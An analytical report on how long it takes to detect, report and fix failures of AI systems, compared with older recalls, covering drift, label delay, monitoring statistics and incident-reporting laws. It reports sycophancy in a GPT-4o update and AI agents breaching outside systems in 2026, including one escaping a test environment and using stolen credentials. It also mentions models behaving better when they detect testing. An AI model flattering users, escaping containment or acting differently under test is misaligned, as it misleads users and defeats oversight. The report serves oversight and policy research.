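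### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

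By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag was therefore three days and the action lag about two, with a partial fix on the first night.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release. In training, the company rates a model's responses and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. The update added ratings based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main rating, which had kept flattery in check. These were the results of the tests:

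| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the user trial than to its experts' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on flattery because people tend to like being flattered.

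If the experts' remarks count as the first warning, OpenAI had a sign of trouble before the first customer used the update. But the experts had not named sycophancy, so their warning was much less specific than the Boeing test pilot's ten-second response to MCAS. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the three-day lag applies to a sudden increase. Earlier versions could have had a milder tendency to flatter for months without causing a similar reaction.

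### Anthropic's three serving bugs

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic had not changed the model itself. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 17 September, gives the dates.

| Bug | Start | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September |
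| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The server bug lasted longest. For its first 24 days it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's programming tool during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misdirected, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

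Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late that month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. They all missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A rough calculation suggests that benchmarks had little chance of detecting the server bug in its early weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If being on the wrong server lowered the share of correct answers from 80% to 70%, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.08 percentage points. By the formula used for Vioxx, detecting that would take about 3.9 million graded answers from before the change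 and as many from after it. With 16% of requests affected, it would take about 10,000 from each period. Checking directly which server had handled each request would have required far fewer, because even at 0.8%, a sample of about 370 requests has a 95% chance of including a misdirected one.

An earlier workaround had hidden the word-selection bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and added the workaround. In August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a component made by another company. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time.

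Anthropic published the dates of two of the bugs about five weeks after the first one started. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that notice on 9 September and pointed out that the company had previously reported other serving bugs, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the word-selection bug had affected another model, Opus 3, and that the company had identified the causes. Both this account and OpenAI's come from the companies responsible. The accounts are more credible because they admit mistakes and give specific dates, but no outsider has checked when the first internal warnings came.

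### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Staff at Cruise knew by the morning after the crash that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian, so detection took less than a day. But Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision and left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of it from another agency and received the full video on 13 October, though Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video the day after the crash. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, and Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its cars in November. A year later, Cruise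 admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In 2026, agents from three companies reached computer systems that belonged to somebody else.

One of OpenAI's systems reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on the date in August, the detection lag was between 44 and 74 days and the reporting lag was between 10 and 40 days.

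Anthropic's models breached outside systems during tests from April onwards, and the company disclosed this on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest breach. Google's case dates from May, and the company confirmed it in September. These intervals include both the time each company took to notice the problem and the time it then took to make a public statement.

All three delays are far longer than the three days OpenAI took to notice ChatGPT's flattery. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT that weekend and could see its answers, but an agent may work for hours without anyone reading what it does.

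### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices are the only kind of AI product with a long public record of recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number as one recall.

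| Cause given by the maker | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the same route. The ASR total hip also took this route, which does not require a trial in patients. The researchers estimate that 3.4% of AI devices are recalled in their first year and 8.2% within five years. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a slightly different set of devices, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall.

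An early recall can mean that a device failed early or that someone was watching closely. Both studies measure time from the date of authorisation, so neither can separate latency from the detection lag. A recall also does not end the problem at once. When Lee's study ended, 108 of the recalls (59%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices tested before sale seem less likely to be recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7), and Ren and colleagues also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. They report that problems with how people used the devices triggered recalls most often. They also found that incorrect use was associated with about three times the rate of recall, but the interval (0.97 to 10.71) is too wide to rule out chance.

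Lee and colleagues found an even stronger association with ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the researchers suggest that investors may press such companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that big companies' devices are used more, which gives their faults more chances to show. The recall data can't settle this because they include the number of units recalled but not how many patients each device has assessed.

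The counts are also uncertain. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" Lee's numbers. The study leaves out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls, so a company could correct a dangerous error in an update without adding to the total. Reports of individual injuries reveal few of the errors the study misses, because hospitals do not have to report malfunctions and a missed diagnosis seldom looks like a device failure.

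### Failures that nobody has found

The cases and counts above leave out failures that are still undetected. As with the withdrawn medicines, this omission makes the typical lag look shorter than it is, especially for new products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so as of October 2026 no recorded lag for it can exceed four years.

The effect can be large. Suppose faults have arisen at a steady rate over the past four years, each undiscovered fault has the same chance of being found every month, and discovery takes six years on average. Only 27% of the faults would have been found by now, after an average of 14 months. A researcher who studied only those faults would conclude that discovery takes about a fifth as long as it does.

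Faster detection in chatbots than in older hospital software is therefore weak evidence that detection has improved. An undiscovered chatbot fault could date from the launch of ChatGPT and would still have to go unnoticed for almost two more years to match the time it took to find the bias in the care-allocation algorithm.

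## Which causes of delay recur with learned systems?

Most of the earlier causes recur with learned systems. Extra cases of a common harm are still hard to see, outsiders lack data that the maker has, and a bad result usually has an innocent explanation. Some of these causes are easier to overcome with software, because its maker can rerun past cases and withdraw a faulty version within hours. But learned systems also add new causes of delay.

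| Cause of delay | Earlier example | With a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| High background rate | Vioxx | Recurs, though use accumulates faster |
| Missing denominator | Vioxx, Takata, GM | Weaker for the maker, which can log every use; recurs for outsiders |
| Damage that comes with age | Takata | Recurs as drift, which can start at any time |
| Changed instrument | JPMorgan | Worsens, because updates are frequent |
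| Innocent explanation | All six cases | Recurs, but is often cheaper to test |

### Harms that happen anyway

Driverless cars have the best public data. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own researchers, found that its cars had a significantly lower rate of injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers did.

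Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report similar evidence in an independent preprint, *Rise of the machines*. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and picked out those a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Up to June 2026, Waymo reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. If a new fault doubled Waymo's rate, its cars would still look far safer than human drivers, so an analyst would have to compare them with their own earlier record to detect the change. Treating that record as exact, the analyst would need about 15 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, and about 82 million for the same chance of detecting a 40% rise.

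Waymo covers those distances quickly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, which implies another 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, detecting the doubling takes about four weeks and the 40% rise about five months. Serious-injury crashes are much harder to monitor, because Waymo's figures imply only about three in 271 million miles. Detecting a doubling would take at least 900 million miles, or more than four years.

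Other companies' crash rates can't be calculated because US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a statement from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which ran the independent study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. This can reveal an unusual weakness at junctions, for example, but it would miss a doubling of every type of crash, because the mix would stay the same.

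An average can also hide a fault that appears only in rare situations. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticizes company dashboards for this in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

Missed diagnoses have a background rate too, since radiologists also overlook things when they work without software. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that commercial products detected about 95% of brain bleeds in validation studies but 87% in clinical use, so misses rose from about 5 to 13 per 100 bleeds. Differences between the patients studied may explain some of this gap, but no single missed bleed would have revealed it.

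Radiologists normally find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this check disappears when no radiologist reads the image, and suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software has called normal.

Two causes of delay, a high background rate and the lack of a comparison group, apply to suicide among chatbot users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 1.2 million of 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *chatgpt sees one million users in mental distress*. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT makes these users safer or less safe.

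Suppose that without the chatbot, 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide each year, which is close to the worldwide rate. Among 800 million users, that is 80,000 deaths a year. A 5% increase in the rate would add 4,000 deaths, and detecting it would take about 64 million person-years of data in each of two groups. ChatGPT's users accumulate that much in a month, but a study would also need to link them to death records and find comparable people who do not use it. People in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which could make it look harmful even if it helped them. A transcript can provide more evidence about what contributed to an individual death than a heart attack provided about the role of Vioxx, but it cannot show what would have happened without the conversation.

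### How performance falls when the model has not changed

A model's performance can fall through drift even though its weights, the numbers set during training, do not wear out. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes two forms of drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, for example when a laboratory buys an instrument that gives different readings. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcomes changes, for example when a new treatment guideline leads patients with the same test results to recover more often.

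Drift can make a model's risk estimates wrong without changing how it ranks patients. The AUC, the measure used for the Epic sepsis model, depends only on whether sicker patients get higher scores, so it stays the same even if every estimated risk is twice as high as it should be. Calibration measures whether the estimates are right, for example, whether about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome.

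*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows how far AUC and the error in predicted bed numbers can diverge. The researchers trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from the next six years. Its AUC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 it had in training, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 understates the model's initial error because it comes from the training data. Both measures got worse mainly between 2020 and 2022, so a hospital tracking the AUC over time would have seen a decline that the six-year average hides.

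*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four anonymous systems in use at one healthcare organisation and found that calibration often deteriorated before the AUC changed noticeably. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients. The sample is small, though, and comes from a single organisation.

Models decay at very different rates. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some decline in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but warns against treating this as the share of medical tools that will degrade. Kolla and colleagues saw relatively little drift in the veterans' risk algorithm between 2016 and 2019, and measured the pandemic's disruption separately. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from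 2008 still had an AUC of 0.85 for patients treated in 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data.

Some apparent decay in a model's performance comes from the metric used to measure it. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that one accuracy score was 0.881 over the first month and 0.777 over the full year. That score depends on the share of claims denied, which had fallen from 45% to 33%. The AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

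Takata's inflators took at least six years to become dangerous in the hottest places, so NHTSA could schedule recalls by age and climate. Drift in learned systems has no comparable timetable. A model can work well for ten years or fail the week after a hospital changes a form.

### Waiting for the right answer

Label delay prevents anyone from measuring a model's errors until the correct answers arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait a blind period, during which managers have to rely on indirect evidence of unknown quality.

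*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that sounds when precision, the share of flagged cases that prove correct, falls by more than 5%. The alarm sounded soon after performance began to fall when labels were available immediately, but it never sounded when labels arrived a month late, partly because the simulation covered only about five weeks.

This example shows how much of the detection lag can come from waiting. A hospital uses a model that gets 5% of cases wrong, and drift raises the error rate to 7%. The hospital knows the old rate well and applies a one-sided test at the 5% significance level. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs about 820 labelled cases, where it would expect 41 errors at the old rate and 57 at the new one. It handles 100 cases a week and learns each outcome after 90 days. The table compares this with 50 such hospitals pooling their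 results, and with a shorter label delay.

| | Time to accumulate 820 cases | Wait for the last labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, 90-day delay | 8 weeks | 13 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 50 hospitals, 90-day delay | 1 day | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| One hospital, 30-day delay | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 50 hospitals, 30-day delay | 1 day | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

Pooling data from all 50 hospitals would detect the rise only eight weeks sooner than one hospital could alone, because outcomes would still take 90 days to learn. A single hospital that learned its outcomes after 30 days would detect the rise slightly sooner than all 50 with the longer delay. Pooling would still prevent many errors, because the 50 hospitals together make 100 extra errors a week. They would make about 1,300 before a pooled test detected the rise, compared with about 2,100 if each worked alone.

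Pooling also assumes that the model is getting worse everywhere. If drift affects only one of the 50 hospitals, the combined error rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. Detecting that rise would take about 1.8 million labelled cases, or seven years, while the affected hospital could detect the drift in its own data in 21 weeks. A shared monitoring system therefore has to test each hospital separately as well. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tests shared monitoring of radiology software, but only in simulation.

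Some warning signs do not require labels. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data gave early warning of trouble. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, cautions that a change in the inputs does not always affect performance. Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's stated confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that such estimates are usually too high under concept drift, when the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) look for disagreement between models and report promising results on hospital data.

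### When the measure changes too

JPMorgan stopped getting warnings about risk when it replaced the model that was supposed to provide them. Companies that run learned systems can make the same mistake whenever they change a model, a metric or the grader that scores outputs, which is often another model.

Suppose a grader catches 80% of a chatbot's errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the reported rate is 4%. The company then switches to a cheaper grader that catches 60%, just as the true rate rises to 7%. The reported rate is now 4.2%, so an increase of 2 percentage points looks like an increase of 0.2. Running both graders on the same answers would reveal the difference between them, as running both VaR models would have done at JPMorgan.

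The US crash data changed in this way in June 2025, when NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash involving an automated car. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that incidents fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the new threshold removed all such crashes from mid-June, and the cars drove the same distance each month, the rate would have fallen to about 5.4 with no improvement in safety. The threshold probably removed fewer, so some of the drop may reflect a real improvement in safety. The mileage is also an estimate, based on two very different figures for Waymo's share of the driving.

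That same month, Waymo changed the main outcomes on its safety dashboard to focus on the most severe crashes. It recorded the change in its release notes (Waymo, 2025), so readers who check them can account for it.

Unannounced supplier updates are harder to handle. If the hospital's supplier replaces the model every four weeks, each version produces only 400 cases. The chance of detecting a rise to 7% in any one version falls from 80% to about 56%, and three newer versions arrive before the first labels for the old one. If the hospital does not know about the updates, it will average the results of good and bad versions together.

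Waymo's public crash rates also combine all its software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. If a new release doubled the injury-crash rate over its first 10 million miles, the overall figure would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. The company says it tests each release separately before using it.

### Blaming the user, the prompt or chance

Driver error is an obvious explanation when a partly automated car crashes. In *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China*, press reports cited distracted driving for 28.7% of crashes involving such cars and 9.8% of crashes involving other vehicles. The drivers may well have been distracted, but the car may have contributed to their distraction. IIHS warns that supervising automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. As with the ASR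 hip, an error that users make far more often with one product may result from a fault in the product.

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, its maker can blame the wording of the request or, because the software chooses its words partly at random, treat the answer as a one-off. If a particular request produces a dangerous answer 2% of the time, an engineer who repeats it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 150 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer is about 95%. Repeating a request 150 times is easy, whereas Takata had to collect old inflators from cars and destroy them to test them.

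The engineer first has to pick the complaint out from thousands of others, which is where Anthropic lost time in August 2025. A hospital may not have assigned anyone to do this. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, describes a lack of clear responsibility for checking AI tools after installation. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) report in *State of the AI* that even the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into clinical use since 2019, has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them.

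### Advice that changes the outcome

A medical model can look less accurate when its alerts help doctors prevent illness. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 100 of those cases. The records then show sepsis in 20% of the flagged patients, not 30%. If engineers retrain the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk.

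The bias can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Alerts prompt doctors to order more tests, which find mild cases that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Kopanitsa notes that a system's own use can influence the outcome labels. Adding more patients or getting labels faster would not correct this. The hospital needs to find out what happens without the advice, for instance by running the model silently for a few months before doctors see its alerts. Once doctors are seeing the alerts, withholding them for some patients is hard to justify if the alerts might save those patients.

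### The same fault in every copy

Australia's registry identified the problem with the ASR hip by comparing it with other hips that surgeons were implanting. If every hospital uses the same model and it gets worse everywhere, no hospital stands out. An analyst can then compare the model only with its past performance or with a different system.

A shared fault also harms more people before anyone reacts. An error in a shared model affects all its users on the same day, whereas a radiologist's bad habit affects only one hospital's patients. But if the error is obvious, having many users makes it easier to find, as happened with ChatGPT's flattery.

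The maker can also withdraw a shared function everywhere at once. In May 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars handled roadworks. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports no crash there related to freeway roadworks in federal records. Waymo therefore acted before the fault had caused a recorded crash in Phoenix, whereas the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second accident.

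A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it does with customers. More tests of the same kind would then only make the maker more confident in a wrong result, as longer humidity tests would have done for Takata. None of the AI failures with dates given earlier has been traced to this, so its effect on detection lags is still unknown.

### Logs, replay, staged release and rollback

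Software can record the version, input, output and time of every use. These records give the maker a denominator for each version's failure rate, which GM lacked for its ignition switches.

With logs, engineers can also replay past inputs through a new version. This is especially useful because the labels for those cases have already arrived. A hospital that handles 100 cases a week has about 5,200 from a year of use, so it could detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7% before installing the update. Replay does not help with drift, because old records do not include next year's patients. It is also less informative for a chatbot, because a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next.

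A staged release limits harm by giving a new version to a few users first, but it slows the collection of evidence. If Waymo gave a faulty release to a tenth of its fleet, it would take about nine months to detect a doubling of injury crashes, instead of four weeks with the whole fleet.

Rollback shortens the action lag. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while carmakers have spent more than a decade replacing Takata's inflators. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospitals set thresholds for suspending a tool and prepare a rollback plan for every update. But rollback only removes faults that an update introduced. It probably won't fix drift, because the previous version was trained on even older data.

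### Do these advantages outweigh the new problems?

There is a good case that learned systems can shorten these delays. GM's investigators failed for years to discover that a part had changed, and NHTSA could not tell which inflators were dangerous until Takata had test-fired thousands of them. A software company with good logs could answer similar questions in an afternoon. Even if detection were no faster, a quick rollback would prevent much of the harm that, in the older cases, occurred after people had recognized the problem. OpenAI fully rolled back the update that made ChatGPT flatter users about five days after releasing it, far sooner than any of the six earlier failures ended.

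However, some of the worst delays had little to do with how hard it was to withdraw the product. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX on any day that winter, but it trusted its warning to pilots. More than 100 healthcare organisations kept using Epic's old sepsis model long after a replacement was available. Data also don't help if nobody examines them. For almost four years, the hospital in the care-allocation study had the records that revealed the bias. The maker usually controls the logs, so outsiders may depend for data on the company that would bear the cost of a withdrawal, as they did with Merck and Takata.

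The advantages probably outweigh the new problems when a fault arrives with an update and is visible in the output, but they are much weaker when the fault appears only in later outcomes. Replaying old cases before release could have caught the rise in errors at the 50 hospitals if an update caused it. If the cause was drift, even an instant shutdown would come after 13 weeks and about 1,300 extra errors.

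## What shortens the delay, and what does it cost in false alarms?

Few remedies have a measured effect on any stage of delay. Some of the best evidence is for joint replacement registries. Australia's registry flagged the ASR hip implant more than two years before the British registry did, though sales continued long after the Australian warning. Most new rules for AI rely on mandatory reporting, which has a discouraging record for cars.

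### What NHTSA did with early-warning data

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in 2000, after a series of fatal tyre failures. Congress wanted to shorten the detection lag by giving NHTSA evidence before a carmaker had decided that a defect existed. Every quarter, carmakers send the agency counts of complaints, warranty claims and dealers' reports, along with details of every claim of death or injury.

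NHTSA received reports of GM's ignition switch fault but still missed it. From 2003 to 2013 GM sent the agency about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled for the switch, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015). The reports covered all kinds of faults, but some described this one exactly. In March 2005 a GM employee wrote that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder.

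NHTSA had 24 codes for sorting such reports, but an average car may have more than 15,000 components. GM filed the knee report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a similar 2007 report under "Electrical", and a bulletin about keys turning by accident under "Steering". NHTSA's contractors filed a 2003 complaint about the switch partly under headlights.

NHTSA also had not consistently worked out what results to expect from its statistical tests if no car had a defect, so it could not distinguish a real excess from chance. In 2011 it compared 22 vehicles that had possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked second for injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones, but the agency did not open an investigation.

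NHTSA also did not check that the data were complete. Its director of defect investigations called the arrangement an "honor system", and the agency had never used its power to inspect carmakers' records. In late 2011 or early 2012, its staff asked one carmaker about inconsistencies. The Center for Auto Safety's *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report* identifies the carmaker as Honda. The staff took no enforcement action until the company admitted in late 2014 that it had left out death and injury claims.

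So TREAD got some facts to the regulator years before the recall but did not shorten the detection lag for GM's switch. NHTSA agreed to carry out all 17 of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*.

### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Four sets of rules now set deadlines for reporting incidents that involve AI.

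| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights or serious disruption of infrastructure | 15 days after the maker or professional user learns of it; 10 days for a death; 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some makers |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving one of the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
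| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | A crash involving automated driving that, for example, kills someone, puts someone in hospital or hits a pedestrian | 5 days; monthly for less serious crashes | NHTSA |

The final reporting deadlines in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act run from when the maker or user becomes aware of a serious incident. This leaves less room for delay than the US car rule, under which the deadline runs from the maker's own decision. Article 73 also limits part of the action lag by giving the national authority seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

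However, the duty will have little force for some time. It formally started on 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, so a maker could sell an old system for years without a duty to report under Article 73. Drift probably would not end the exemption, because it does not change the design.

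The European Commission has also been slow to explain the duty. Article 73 called for guidance by August 2025, but the Commission published a draft for consultation that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed it as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

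- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

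### Which AI incidents would these rules have covered?

This table applies each rule as written to the dated AI failures, ignoring start dates.

| Incident | EU Article 73 | California and New York | NHTSA's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care-allocation algorithm | Possibly, as discrimination | No | No |
| Epic's sepsis model | Probably not; injuries fall under medical-device rules | No | No |
| ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's serving bugs | No | No | No |
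| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | No; vehicle rules apply | No | Yes |
| Agents that reached outside systems in 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | No |

Only the Cruise crash was clearly covered by NHTSA's order. An earlier version, then in force, required a report within one day and an update within ten. Cruise filed its reports but left out the dragging, so a shorter deadline would not have helped.

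In the most serious of the agent incidents, in July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply. EU law separately requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and this duty might cover an attack like this one.

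Extending California's 15-day deadline to such break-ins would mainly shorten the reporting lag. In the Medicare incident, it could have saved up to 25 days, but it would not have shortened the longer time OpenAI took to notice the break-in. OpenAI's own August proposal addresses that earlier stage by asking California to require developers to monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

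Outsiders may learn little from the reports California does receive. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and the state's first summary, due on 1 January 2027, will be anonymised (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

### Outside evaluators and registries of models

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The promises are voluntary and too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on detection delays. Days earlier, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI laws had called on companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties would verify. According to KTVU, Illinois passed the first US law requiring outside safety auditors in 2026.

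Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag if they can see logs and test results that companies do not publish. They could also shorten the reporting lag, but only if they are free to go to a regulator. At Boeing, some employees who acted for the FAA knew about the slow response to MCAS but apparently never told the agency. An evaluator from another organisation should be more independent than those employees were, though perhaps not if the AI company pays for the work or can end the evaluator's access. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the California law gives evaluation providers no protection from retaliation.

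Registries of deployed models could supply the missing denominator, but in most proposals and laws a "registry" is only a list of systems. The EU AI Act requires makers to list many high-risk systems in a database. This will help regulators see what is on sale, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from it, because it will not record each use or its outcome. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI programme is closer to a joint registry, because it collects the results of imaging software from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. Such a registry could let hospitals discover within months that a product performs worse than its rivals, if the hospitals use different products.

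### How many false alarms does speed cost?

Any of these sources of data needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose a regulator tracks 1,000 combinations of product and fault. Each normally produces 25 reports a month, and a real defect raises that to 35. The regulator investigates whenever a month's count reaches a threshold. If reports arrive independently, the results are:

| Reports in a month that trigger an alarm | Average time to detect a defect | False alarms a year |
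|---|---|---|
| 34 | 1.7 months | 600 |
| 38 | 3.0 months | 110 |
| 42 | 7.3 months | 14 |
| 46 | 24 months | 1 |

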